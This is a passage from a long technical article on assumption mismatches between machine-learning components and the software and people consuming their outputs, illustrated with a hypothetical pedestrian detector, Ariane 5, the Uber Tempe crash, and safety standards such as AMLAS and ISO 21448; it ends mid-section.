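# Assumption mismatches between machine-learning components and the software and people that use their outputs

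## How a system can fail when its model meets its specification

Machine-learning models usually work as parts of larger systems. A model that finds pedestrians in camera images passes its detections to software that decides whether to brake. A model that estimates a patient's risk passes a number to a rule or to a doctor. Often one group builds the model and another builds the software or makes the decisions that rely on its output, and each group makes assumptions about the other's work. When one of those assumptions is wrong, the system can fail even though each part meets its specification. Software engineers described this kind of failure in the 1990s, well before learned models were common in products.

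In a hypothetical case, a team builds a pedestrian detector for a car. Its specification sets one target, which is that at least 90% of the detector's reports on an agreed set of test images must correspond to real pedestrians. Each report carries a score between 0 and 1. On the test set, the detector makes 1,000 reports. Of these, 800 have scores close to 0.99, and 784 of them are correct. The other 200 have scores close to 0.9, and 140 of them are correct. In total, 924 of the 1,000 reports are correct, so the detector passes.

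A second team writes the braking rule. Hard braking can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, so the car should brake hard only when a pedestrian is at least 85% likely to be there. Otherwise, it should slow gently and take another image. The rule uses the detector's score as that likelihood, so the car brakes hard at a score of 0.9. The team expects 20 of 200 such stops to be needless, but 60 are, because only 70% of the reports with this score are real. Since 70% is below the 85% threshold, the car should have slowed gently every time. Yet neither team has missed a requirement. The detector's specification contains nothing about scores, and the braking code does what the second team intended.

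The braking rule is a *consumer* of the detector. A consumer is any program or person that uses a model's output, such as a fusion filter (which merges readings from several sensors), a planner or a decision rule. The *interface* is what passes between the model and its consumer, here a box drawn in an image and a score, along with the agreed meaning of each. The *specification* is the written statement of what the model must do and under which conditions. An *assumption mismatch* exists when a consumer relies on a property of the output that the specification omits or includes only for other conditions.

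Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt (2019), in *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a gap between what people assume about the parts of a system and the "actual guarantees" those parts provide. They trace it to a division of labour in which data scientists build the model, software engineers integrate it and operations staff run it, often with different vocabularies. They use "mismatch" more broadly than the definition above, so that it also covers problems such as a model needing more computing power than the operators have. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, interviewed practitioners and found that, even under this broader definition, wrong assumptions were most often about the trained model.

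A mismatch differs from both an ordinary model error and a software bug. Each false detection in the example is a model error, and the specification allows a false detection rate of up to 10%. The failure comes from what the braking team believed about those errors as a group. A software bug is code that departs from what its programmers intended, and it is fixed in that code. In the braking case, either team could make the repair, by adjusting the scores until they match observed frequencies or by changing how the rule uses them, but the specification doesn't assign the repair to either team.

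Unit tests don't reliably expose a mistaken assumption, because the person who writes the test often shares it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a language-model agent system, describes a function that looked for a registry file in three places, while the deployment process had put it in a fourth. The component fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days without anyone noticing. The unit tests passed throughout because the people who wrote them had laid out the test files using the same wrong assumption about the registry's location.

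Requirements engineers write D, S ⊨ R to mean that if the domain assumptions D hold and the machine satisfies its specification S, then the requirement R is met. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies this notation to learned components. If the braking rule is the machine, the detector is part of its domain, and D includes the assumption that detections scored 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. That assumption is false, so R can fail even when the braking rule fully satisfies S.

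### What consumers most often assume

Three properties come up again and again.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out true. The braking rule above depended on calibration. More generally, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) states that the designer of any rule that switches behaviour according to confidence must either assume or verify some relationship between confidence and error. Assuming this relationship without verifying it is risky for detectors. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors built on deep neural networks are miscalibrated even on data resembling their training data.

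A perfectly calibrated object detector can still miss many pedestrians, because calibration compares the detector's confidence with its precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and a missed object never receives a score. A planner that steers through a gap because the detector reported nothing there is therefore relying on a property that calibration does not measure. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) identifies this inference from "no object" to "safe" as a source of overconfidence.

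*Operating coverage* is the set of conditions in which the model's stated performance holds. A night-time braking function that uses a detector tested only in daylight relies on that detector outside its coverage. Bennaceur and colleagues tested a standard pedestrian detector in a driving simulator with the weather held fixed. It consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. Coverage therefore includes who is in the scene as well as light and weather. In 50% fog, the detector again missed the children and occasionally detected adults late, though the fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian.

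Good calibration doesn't ensure that a detector finds the objects it needs to find. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work in which recalibrating a detector's scores improved their calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The review also points out that a score threshold tuned on data like the training data doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions change.

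A model's *error distribution* covers the frequency, size, location and clustering of its errors, not just their average rate. A tracker that can bridge single missed frames may lose a pedestrian when ten misses come in a row. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of them. With that average, it might miss one image every second, which hardly matters, or every image for one second in ten, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres. In tests where an automated car followed another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the rate of collision-free runs rose with detection frequency only up to about 75%, a figure specific to that car and task, and then levelled off. The length of the gaps without a detection had a much larger effect, and a specification that set only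 the detection frequency would have left gap length out.

### Writing the assumption down

Programmers have long specified functions with *preconditions*, which the caller must meet, and *postconditions*, which the function must satisfy when the preconditions are met. For example, a square-root function's precondition is that its input is not negative, and its postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals the input. If a caller passes −4, the error is in the calling code.

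An *assume-guarantee contract* extends the idea to whole components. It states what the component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if that assumption holds. The two contracts for the invented car would look like this.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Images resemble the agreed test images | At least 90% of reports are real pedestrians |
| Braking rule | Of reports with score 0.9, about 90% are real, wherever the car drives | Hard braking only when a pedestrian is at least 85% likely |

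Comparing the two rows shows, without a test drive, that the detector's guarantee does not imply the braking rule's assumption. Someone has to either *discharge* that assumption, which means showing by proof, testing or monitoring that the detector satisfies it, or rewrite the rule so that it assumes less. Researchers have formal versions of such contracts, with rules for combining them.

The analogy is limited because a square root is right or wrong on every call, so one wrong result proves a violation. A guarantee about a learned model usually concerns frequencies over many cases, so a single false detection can't violate it. The guarantee also holds only for a particular population of cases, which is why the "assumes" column is so important.

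### Why learned components are prone to this

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an assessment of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, discusses how to specify pedestrian recognition. Nobody has a good specification for this task, which is largely why engineers train a model to do it instead of programming it. In place of a specification, they have a training set and a score averaged over further examples. The paper describes a training set as "not an adequate substitute for a specification", since it is necessarily incomplete and may not represent the inputs the system will receive.

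An average score leaves most of a model's behaviour unspecified. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that one training pipeline can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave very differently in deployment. The designers of software that uses one of these models may have unknowingly tuned the software to a peculiarity of that model.

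An accuracy score also leaves out timing. When Bennaceur and colleagues replaced their detector with a larger version, mean average precision, the usual summary of detection accuracy, rose from 0.47 to 0.55. Processing time also rose, from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per inference, and at short distances the car still braked too late. They attribute the late braking to the added delay, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in 1.6 milliseconds, so something else in the simulated control loop probably contributed.

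Improving one component can even make the system's output worse. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses an image-captioning system in which one model detects objects, a second writes candidate sentences and a third picks the best sentence. For a picture of a teddy bear, the system produced a caption that mentioned a nonexistent computer. Researchers then corrected the object list by hand, removing the computer and giving every real object full confidence. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, although there was no person in the picture. Kästner and colleagues suggest that a downstream model may learn to compensate for the usual mistakes of the model before it. If so, the downstream model depends on those mistakes, which no developer would think to include in a specification.

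They also concede that ordinary software is less tidy than textbooks make it look. Most of its specifications are informal, and many exist only in someone's head. But they think a programmer can in principle state the missing specification when a dispute arises, and everyone can then work out which component was at fault. For a learned model, there is often no such specification to state. The model fits the task to some degree, and degrees of fit, in their words, do "not compose nicely".

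### Why a component-by-component failure table misses it

Safety engineers commonly examine a system with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences. For the invented car, the rows might include a dirty lens, a detector that falls below its 90% target and a brake actuator that sticks. The 60 needless stops do not fit naturally in this table because they occur when the lens is clean, the detector is above target and the actuator works. An analyst who already suspected the scores could add a row for the stops, but asking how each component can fail would not lead an analyst to them.

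Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that analysing components separately can miss failures in which every component meets its specification, because it assumes that components behave the same alone as they do in the whole and that analysts can combine the separate results afterwards. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was meant to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. Engineers expected the legs to produce false signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. Developers had the software start reading the sensors early to spread the processor's workload, and it shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that every component performed as designed. Leveson and Thomas advocate STPA, so their claims about how much more it finds than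 FMEA deserve some caution, but the lander example does not depend on those claims.

Incomplete specifications also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. *SETA* (2026), which covers fault attribution in systems made of several AI components, warns against blaming the first component that visibly violates its specification. The cause may be an error further upstream that the incomplete specification there didn't prohibit.

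### Architectural mismatch and Ariane 5

The idea is older than its application to machine learning. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes an attempt to build Aesop, a generator of software-design tools, largely from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two communication mechanisms. Each had already been used in several projects. The team expected to combine them in six months with one person-year of work. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the resulting system was slow and hard to maintain.

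Garlan and colleagues attributed almost all of the trouble to conflicting assumptions. Three of the packages each had their own main loop for handling events, and the loops were incompatible. The database's designers had assumed that tools would never cooperate directly, so its locking mechanism treated cooperation as conflict. Garlan and colleagues called such clashes between the assumptions that reusable parts make about the system around them *architectural mismatch*. They noted that the assumptions were almost always implicit, which made them very hard to analyse before building the system. Their first remedy was to document the assumptions explicitly, which they expected to help designers find mismatches sooner but not to remove them. In 2009, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom still considered architectural mismatch an important concern for software engineering.

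In June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, useful only before lift-off, kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because Ariane 4 had once needed it to. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The value stayed below this limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but it exceeded the limit on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

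The conversion failed in the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, in the active one, which ran identical software. Both shut down, as their specification required after any such error. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up. The failure involved two successive mismatches. The old code relied on the old trajectory, and the main computer treated anything the unit sent as a measurement.

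The engineers had found seven variables at risk of this conversion error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed physical limits or wide margins made those safe. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no unit-level test covered it, and the full flight simulations used software stand-ins instead of the real units. The Board notes that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". It still attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the unit's software, so Ariane 5 is a less clear example than the braking car. It also recommends reviewing all flight software to identify every implicit assumption about the values that equipment provides, and checking each one against the restrictions on that equipment's use.

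Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the loss of Ariane 5 a "reuse specification error". The 16-bit limit appeared in a document but not in the code, where a one-line precondition could have stated it. They think such contracts would probably have prevented the crash, but another engineer, Ken Garlington, disputed this. A check during flight would have achieved little by itself, because the software did detect the error and shut down as specified. Jézéquel and Meyer's argument is stronger for the months before launch, when a reviewer who read the precondition would have had a reason to ask for Ariane 5's horizontal velocities.

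## Listing what each consumer assumes

The Ariane 5 board recommended searching the software for implicit assumptions about its inputs, and the same kind of review works for learned models. For each field the model outputs, someone finds every program and person that uses it. Design diagrams show only the intended consumers, and engineers often add others later, such as a dashboard or a script that picks images for retraining. Searching the code for the field's name finds more of these consumers than checking the diagrams does.

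The next step is to read each consumer's code, especially its constants. If a tracker forgets an object after five images without a detection, its programmer has in effect estimated how long the detector can miss an object that is still there. People often set such numbers by adjusting them until the system behaves well with one version of the detector. The number five then reflects that version's pattern of misses, and the reason for choosing it may be undocumented.

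For each field, five questions bring out most of what a consumer depends on:

- What does the field mean?
- How often may it be wrong, and by how much?
- Do the errors cluster in time, in place or on one kind of object?
- When may it be absent, and what does the consumer do then?
- How late may it arrive?

It helps to answer these questions from the code before asking the programmer. A programmer may know that a detector's errors aren't independent and still have written a filter that is correct only if they are.

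The table below applies the questions to the hypothetical car with the pedestrian detector. The detector processes ten images a second. For each image, it sends a list of objects, each with a class (pedestrian, bicycle or vehicle), a score and a position. A tracker links entries from successive images into moving objects. A planner, which includes the braking rule, decides how to drive around them.

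| Field | Question | What the consumer does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the list | Meaning | Planner treats road with no tracked object on it as free | The detector finds every object that matters |
| Entry in the list | Clustering | Tracker reports an object to the planner after three matching entries in a row | False entries rarely recur in the same place |
| Entry in the list | Absence | Tracker deletes an object after five images without a match | The detector never misses a real object five times in a row |
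| Class | Meaning | Planner predicts an object's path from its class | Objects move in the usual way for their class |
| Class | Errors | Tracker matches an entry to an earlier object only if the classes agree | An object's class stays the same from image to image |
| Score | Meaning | Braking rule compares the score with 0.85 | The score is the probability that the object is real |
| Position | Errors | Tracker allows for a typical error of 0.5 metres at any distance | Positions are as accurate at 60 metres as at 10 |
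| Position | Clustering | Tracker averages successive positions | An error in one image does not carry over to the next |
| Whole list | Lateness | Tracker treats every list as 80 milliseconds old | Processing always takes the same time |

The constant in the second row is reasonable, but it relies on false entries being independent. If they were, and one entry in ten was false, three consecutive entries would all be false only once in 1,000 times, so waiting for three would be ample protection. But a poster of a person can fool the detector in image after image. The last row matters because the car is moving. If a list is 200 milliseconds old instead of 80, a car at 50 km/h is about 1.7 metres closer to the pedestrian than the tracker estimates.

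Meeting the detector's 90% target doesn't establish any of the nine assumptions in the table. The teams still have to verify each one, with a calibration test for the score, or rewrite the code that relies on it. Whether an assumption is worth this effort depends on the hazards it could cause if false. A working version of the table would also record where each assumption appears in the code, who is responsible for it, and which version of the detector it was last checked against.

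### What teams leave unsaid

Lewis and colleagues collected examples of information that one team needed and another never passed on. Between November 2019 and July 2020, they held 20 one-hour interviews with people who had developed or deployed operational machine-learning systems, all of them contacts from current or earlier work. They split the transcripts into segments. Two researchers independently judged whether each segment described a mismatch, and a third reviewed the disagreements. A segment counted as a mismatch only if someone had made an incorrect assumption about part of the system and sharing information would have prevented the problem.

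This produced 140 mismatches. One mismatch could involve several missing pieces of information, so the researchers sorted 232 such pieces into seven categories.

| Subject of the missing information | Share | Most common gap within the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data; specifications (17% each) |
| Operational environment | 16% | Logs and measurements from the running system (54%) |
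| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected it (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%) |
| Operational data | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How someone prepared it from the raw data (62%) |

Four kinds of gap in the first row come closest to cases where a consumer relies on an unspecified property: missing specifications, unstated decisions and limitations, unexplained output and missing evaluation results. Together they make up about a fifth of the 232. One software engineer had never managed to get the data scientists to describe the components, their specifications or a reasonable test to run on them. When engineers did receive test data, it often wasn't enough. The data scientists had supplied exact outputs, but the engineers needed acceptable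 ranges, as well as examples of faulty or unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers then sent a survey to the interviewees, who passed it on to colleagues. The 31 respondents included 16 data scientists, 10 software engineers, and 5 people in operations or management. All 16 data scientists rated evaluation metrics as important or very important to share about the trained model, compared with 8 of the 10 engineers. All 10 engineers gave that rating to test cases, to the model's limitations and the decisions behind it, and to the information needed to interpret its output. All 5 people in operations or management gave it to system configuration, such as the processors and libraries a model needs, as did 12 of the data scientists and 7 of the engineers.

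Lewis and colleagues suggest that these different priorities may contribute to mismatches. Their survey only weakly supports this, since 15 of the 16 data scientists also thought it important to share how to interpret the output. It may matter more that most interviewees, when asked to suggest survey participants, couldn't identify an operations person on their team. Whoever lists the assumptions may have to find out who will run the system.

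Because the study excluded problems that shared information couldn't have solved, it also can't be used to estimate what proportion of failures better documentation would prevent. There is broader evidence that the difficulties extend beyond one circle of contacts. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components*, by Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, combined 50 interview and survey studies, with more than 4,758 participants in total, and found that practitioners struggled at stages from requirements to quality assurance.

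### Descriptors that software can compare

To let software find mismatches, Lewis and colleagues proposed in their 2019 plan a *descriptor* for each part of a system, a file that lists the part's attributes in a fixed format. They would express each kind of mismatch as a formula over those attributes. For example, a mismatch exists if the memory a model needs, listed in one descriptor, exceeds the memory of the production computer, listed in another. The formula for comparing training data with operational data could be a chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. The researchers hoped for 90% agreement from practitioners on the scheme and a demonstration that detected two or three mismatches in one project.

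The descriptors now exist, along with *TEC*, an open-source tool for recording them and detecting mismatches. It comes from CMU SEI, the institute at Carnegie Mellon University where Lewis and colleagues work, and its documentation gives no figures for mismatches found in real projects. The eight descriptors cover the system context, raw data, data pipeline, training data, trained model, development environment, production environment and production data. None is devoted to the software that uses the model's output, although the system context includes how people will use the model. The tracker's five-image limit therefore has no obvious place in them, and someone would still have to find it in the code.

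Lewis and Kästner also co-wrote the 2023 paper on MLTE, a process and Python package for testing models that begins with a negotiation between the model's developers and the project's stakeholders. MLTE's *Negotiation Card* has spaces for the system's goals and the metrics and baselines for each. Its sample goal is to identify recordings of a particular person's voice, and the sample metric is accuracy above 90%. A team that wrote down only this would be in the same position as the pedestrian detector's team, but the negotiation at least gives the consumer's developers a chance to ask about clustering and delays. MLTE is still being developed. The feed *recent updates for mlte* from PyPI, the public Python package index, lists releases in December 2025 and February 2026, and PyPI has since added version 2.7.0.

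### Assumptions behind published proofs

Researchers who prove that a system is safe have to state their assumptions, so their papers are one place to look for careful descriptions of model interfaces. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls something physical, such as a car or robot. The papers dealt with control, verification and safety checks during operation, and contained 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees.

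Li and colleagues describe an assumption as the link between a proof and the world. A proof concerns a mathematical model *m* and the data or other material *x* used in the design. The real system *w* operates in an environment *e*. If Ĝ is the property proved on paper, G the same property in reality and A the assumption, then

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

where ⊨ means "satisfies". If A is false, the proof is still valid, but it no longer gives a reason to trust the real system.

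They labelled each assumption by subject and grouped the labels into four categories. Modelling assumptions, about the mathematical description and how well it fits, made up 53.8% of the labels. External constraints, such as other road users, faults and the simulators a method relies on, made up 19.0%. Physical assumptions, including actuator limits, timing and the starting state, made up 18.7%. The remaining 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Papers that used neural networks rarely stated assumptions specific to the network and usually treated it like any other mathematical function.

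The 8.5% figure partly reflects the choice of papers, since a proof about a controller that receives the exact position of everything needs no assumptions about perception. Li and colleagues also warn that they may have counted some sensing assumptions under their broadest label, which covers the way a paper simplifies the system, and that engineers of deployed systems may know things that papers omit.

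One paper in the survey, by Yang and Ozay, states a precise assumption about missing measurements. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most *k* measurements are missing in every window of *m*. An engineer can check that against recorded drives, and it limits how many misses can occur close together. Li and colleagues recommend that more papers state such limits, along with limits on noise and delay and minimum detection rates for safety-critical classes, and that they show how a result changes when the assumption becomes stricter or looser. The team with the tracker could do the same by deleting two, five and then ten detections in a row from a recording and seeing when the car begins to drive badly.

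### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the car's software predicted where an object would go. The software first classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The class helped determine the object's goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along it. The software then combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, its *tracking history*, but stopped using that history whenever the class changed. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

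The log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows the effect on the woman's predicted path.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
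| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors kept detecting her, but for more than four seconds the software did not predict that her path would cross the car's. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it detected an emergency but held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. By then, braking within the software's limits could not prevent the collision, so the software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

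The path predictor relied on an object's class staying the same long enough to build up a history. This assumption is in the fifth row of the table for the hypothetical car. Someone reading Uber's code to find out how often the class may be wrong would have found the line that discarded the history. Uber could then have counted class changes in its recorded drives.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. The class remained "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software about a second of history, but it still predicted movement along the left lane. The assumption in the fourth row, that objects move in the usual way for their class, was also false. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when the class changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. When Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version, the software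 recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included other changes too, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

The crucial row looks more obvious in hindsight than it would have been at the time. Discarding the history of a reclassified object is defensible if the earlier positions might belong to something else. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, which must have made the design look sound. A complete table for such a car could also have hundreds of rows, with nothing to mark this one as important. The pedestrian row would have been easier to foresee, because Uber's operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks and their training covered such crossings.

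The false assumption also doesn't fully explain the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

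Uber assumed that the operator would notice the hazard and take over during the one-second braking delay, although the software did not alert her when the delay began. Anyone listing the software's consumers would have had to include her and ask what would happen if she was looking away. Research since the 1980s had already found that people are worse at noticing when automation fails if failures are rare.

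## Deriving the model's requirements from the system's hazards

A table of assumptions doesn't specify how good the model has to be. The hypothetical car's tracker relies on the detector never missing a real object five times in a row, but no team can guarantee that. Someone has to decide how often five misses in a row would be acceptable, based on the harm that would follow.

Safety engineers therefore start from the *hazard*, a behaviour of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a person in the road. They write a *system safety requirement* that limits the hazard, then work out how much of that requirement the model must meet.

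### The chain in AMLAS and the ISO standards

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), describes this chain in detail and separates two steps that teams often combine. Engineers first write a requirement for the component that mentions neither machine learning nor any metric. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. Developers then translate this into measurable properties of the model's output, such as placing pedestrians within five pixels of their true position and identifying people with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

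The rest of the system affects both steps. A second sensor or an attentive human can reduce what the model has to achieve. Any assumption found during the translation must be added to the written description of the environment or made a requirement. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking the requirements by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them exactly. The simulation is most informative if the simulated detector makes its permitted errors in the worst pattern the requirements allow.

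AMLAS, first published in February 2021, takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. For cars, that level can come from ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ISO 21448 a company chooses an acceptance criterion, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, and breaks it down into measurable targets for each class of driving scenario.

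Abbaspour and colleagues applied the standard to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Because the driver remains responsible, their ISO 26262 analysis put unintended activation in the lowest class, which carries no safety requirements. Their ISO 21448 analysis still found a hazard, because the perception software could mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one and the driver would let go of the wheel. They therefore required the car to use diverse sensing methods to confirm that it is within its *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions it is designed for. However, they assumed for the sake of the example that the risk was unacceptable, and the requirement does not specify an error rate for the model.

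ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to learned components. One clause covers deriving safety requirements for these components, including limits on insufficient outputs and the choice of metrics and thresholds, but hazard analysis is left to the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this approach assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component, and says no one has done so for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and ask the driver to take over in others. ISO/PAS 8800 is still in force, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026.

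Suppliers often have to build a detector before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262 has long allowed for this with the *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes a set of requirements and conditions of use, develops the part to meet them and hands over the assumptions with the part. For example, a detector supplier might state that the tracker must tolerate two missed images in a row. The carmaker must then check each assumption against the actual car and change the part or the car where one fails. The method works only for assumptions that the supplier thinks to state.

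### A pedestrian 29 metres ahead

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and brakes at 6 m/s². It takes half a second from the moment the tracker confirms the pedestrian until the brakes act. The distance the car needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 23 metres.

The tracker must therefore confirm the pedestrian by the time the car is 23 metres away. Suppose it does this once the detector has found the pedestrian in three of five successive images. At ten images a second, the car travels 5.6 metres between the first image and the fifth. If the pedestrian comes into view about 29 metres ahead, the tracker has only these five images to confirm the pedestrian in time.

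Now let the detector miss a pedestrian in 10% of images. Confirmation fails if it misses three or more of the five. If misses are independent, the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

But successive images are nearly identical, so whatever hides the pedestrian in one, such as a dark coat against a dark wall, probably hides them in the next. The table shows how much this matters when the average miss rate stays the same. Its two middle rows are based on the assumption that the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the previous image.

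| Pattern of misses | Images missed | Confirmation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.9% |
| Runs of two images on average | 10% | 5.6% |
| Runs of five images on average | 10% | 9.1% |
| All five images or none | 10% | 10% |

To set a limit, the team also needs to know how often the situation arises. Suppose a car meets such a pedestrian once every 10,000 km, and the system safety requirement allows one resulting collision per 100 million km. If every failed confirmation leads to a collision, confirmation may fail in one encounter in 10,000. A miss rate of about 2.2% meets this limit if misses are independent, but the rate must be 0.01% if they are fully correlated. A requirement that limits only the miss rate is therefore either far too weak or needlessly strict, depending on how correlated the misses are.

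A better requirement limits the pattern itself: for pedestrians 23 to 29 metres ahead, the detector may miss three or more of five successive images in at most 0.01% of encounters. Even with no failures, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent encounters. Teams can assign part of the requirement to another sensor, although that helps less if both sensors tend to miss the same people. In the car-following simulations described earlier, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* found that a car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short enough.

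*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of calculation into a general method. It addresses safety arguments that have a crash rate at the top and a detection rate at the bottom, such as at most 89 crashes per million miles and 87% of traffic lights identified, without connecting the two. The paper connects them with *hazardous misperception patterns*, each of which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For a car waiting to turn left, the dangerous sequences are those that make the road look clear when another car is coming. For each pattern, engineers set upper limits on how often the scenario arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often a crash follows. They must also show that their patterns cover every dangerous sequence. The argument assumes that all components other than perception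 work as designed.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the method to a case where a car is stopped ahead. The tracker is set to drop an object after nine successive misses by the detector, and physics determines that five more misses lead to a crash. Changing the tracker's setting therefore changes what the detector must achieve.

Deriving a rate also requires data on how people and cars behave. Using recordings of highway driving, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimated that only 19.9% of severe perception errors could become vehicle failures. Even so, severe misses had to be rarer than one in 10,000 for the car to match human drivers on severe accidents. This calculation assumed the miss rate doesn't depend on speed.

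### Why average scores make poor requirements

The pedestrian requirement applies to a six-metre stretch of road. An average score also includes parked cars, distant cyclists and people on the far pavement, so a detector can raise its average by improving on these without getting any better within that stretch.

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how many perception errors matter. They ran three detection and tracking systems on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and compared the output for cars and trucks with human-checked annotations. They counted each continuing error as one event and excluded events in which the two vehicles could not plausibly meet within five seconds.

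For each missed vehicle, they calculated the hardest braking that would have been needed to avoid it. For a stationary object, this is the stopping-distance formula rearranged: *a* = *v*²/[2(*R* − *vt*)], where *R* is the distance to the object. In the example above, a pedestrian whom the tracker confirms at 30 metres requires braking at 4.2 m/s². At 15 metres, the required braking is 12 m/s², which exceeds the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues treat as a car's limit. For each phantom vehicle, they multiplied the average braking it would cause by its duration to get the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. They set the threshold for a critical error at 4 m/s² of required braking for a miss and 2.5 m/s of lost speed for a phantom.

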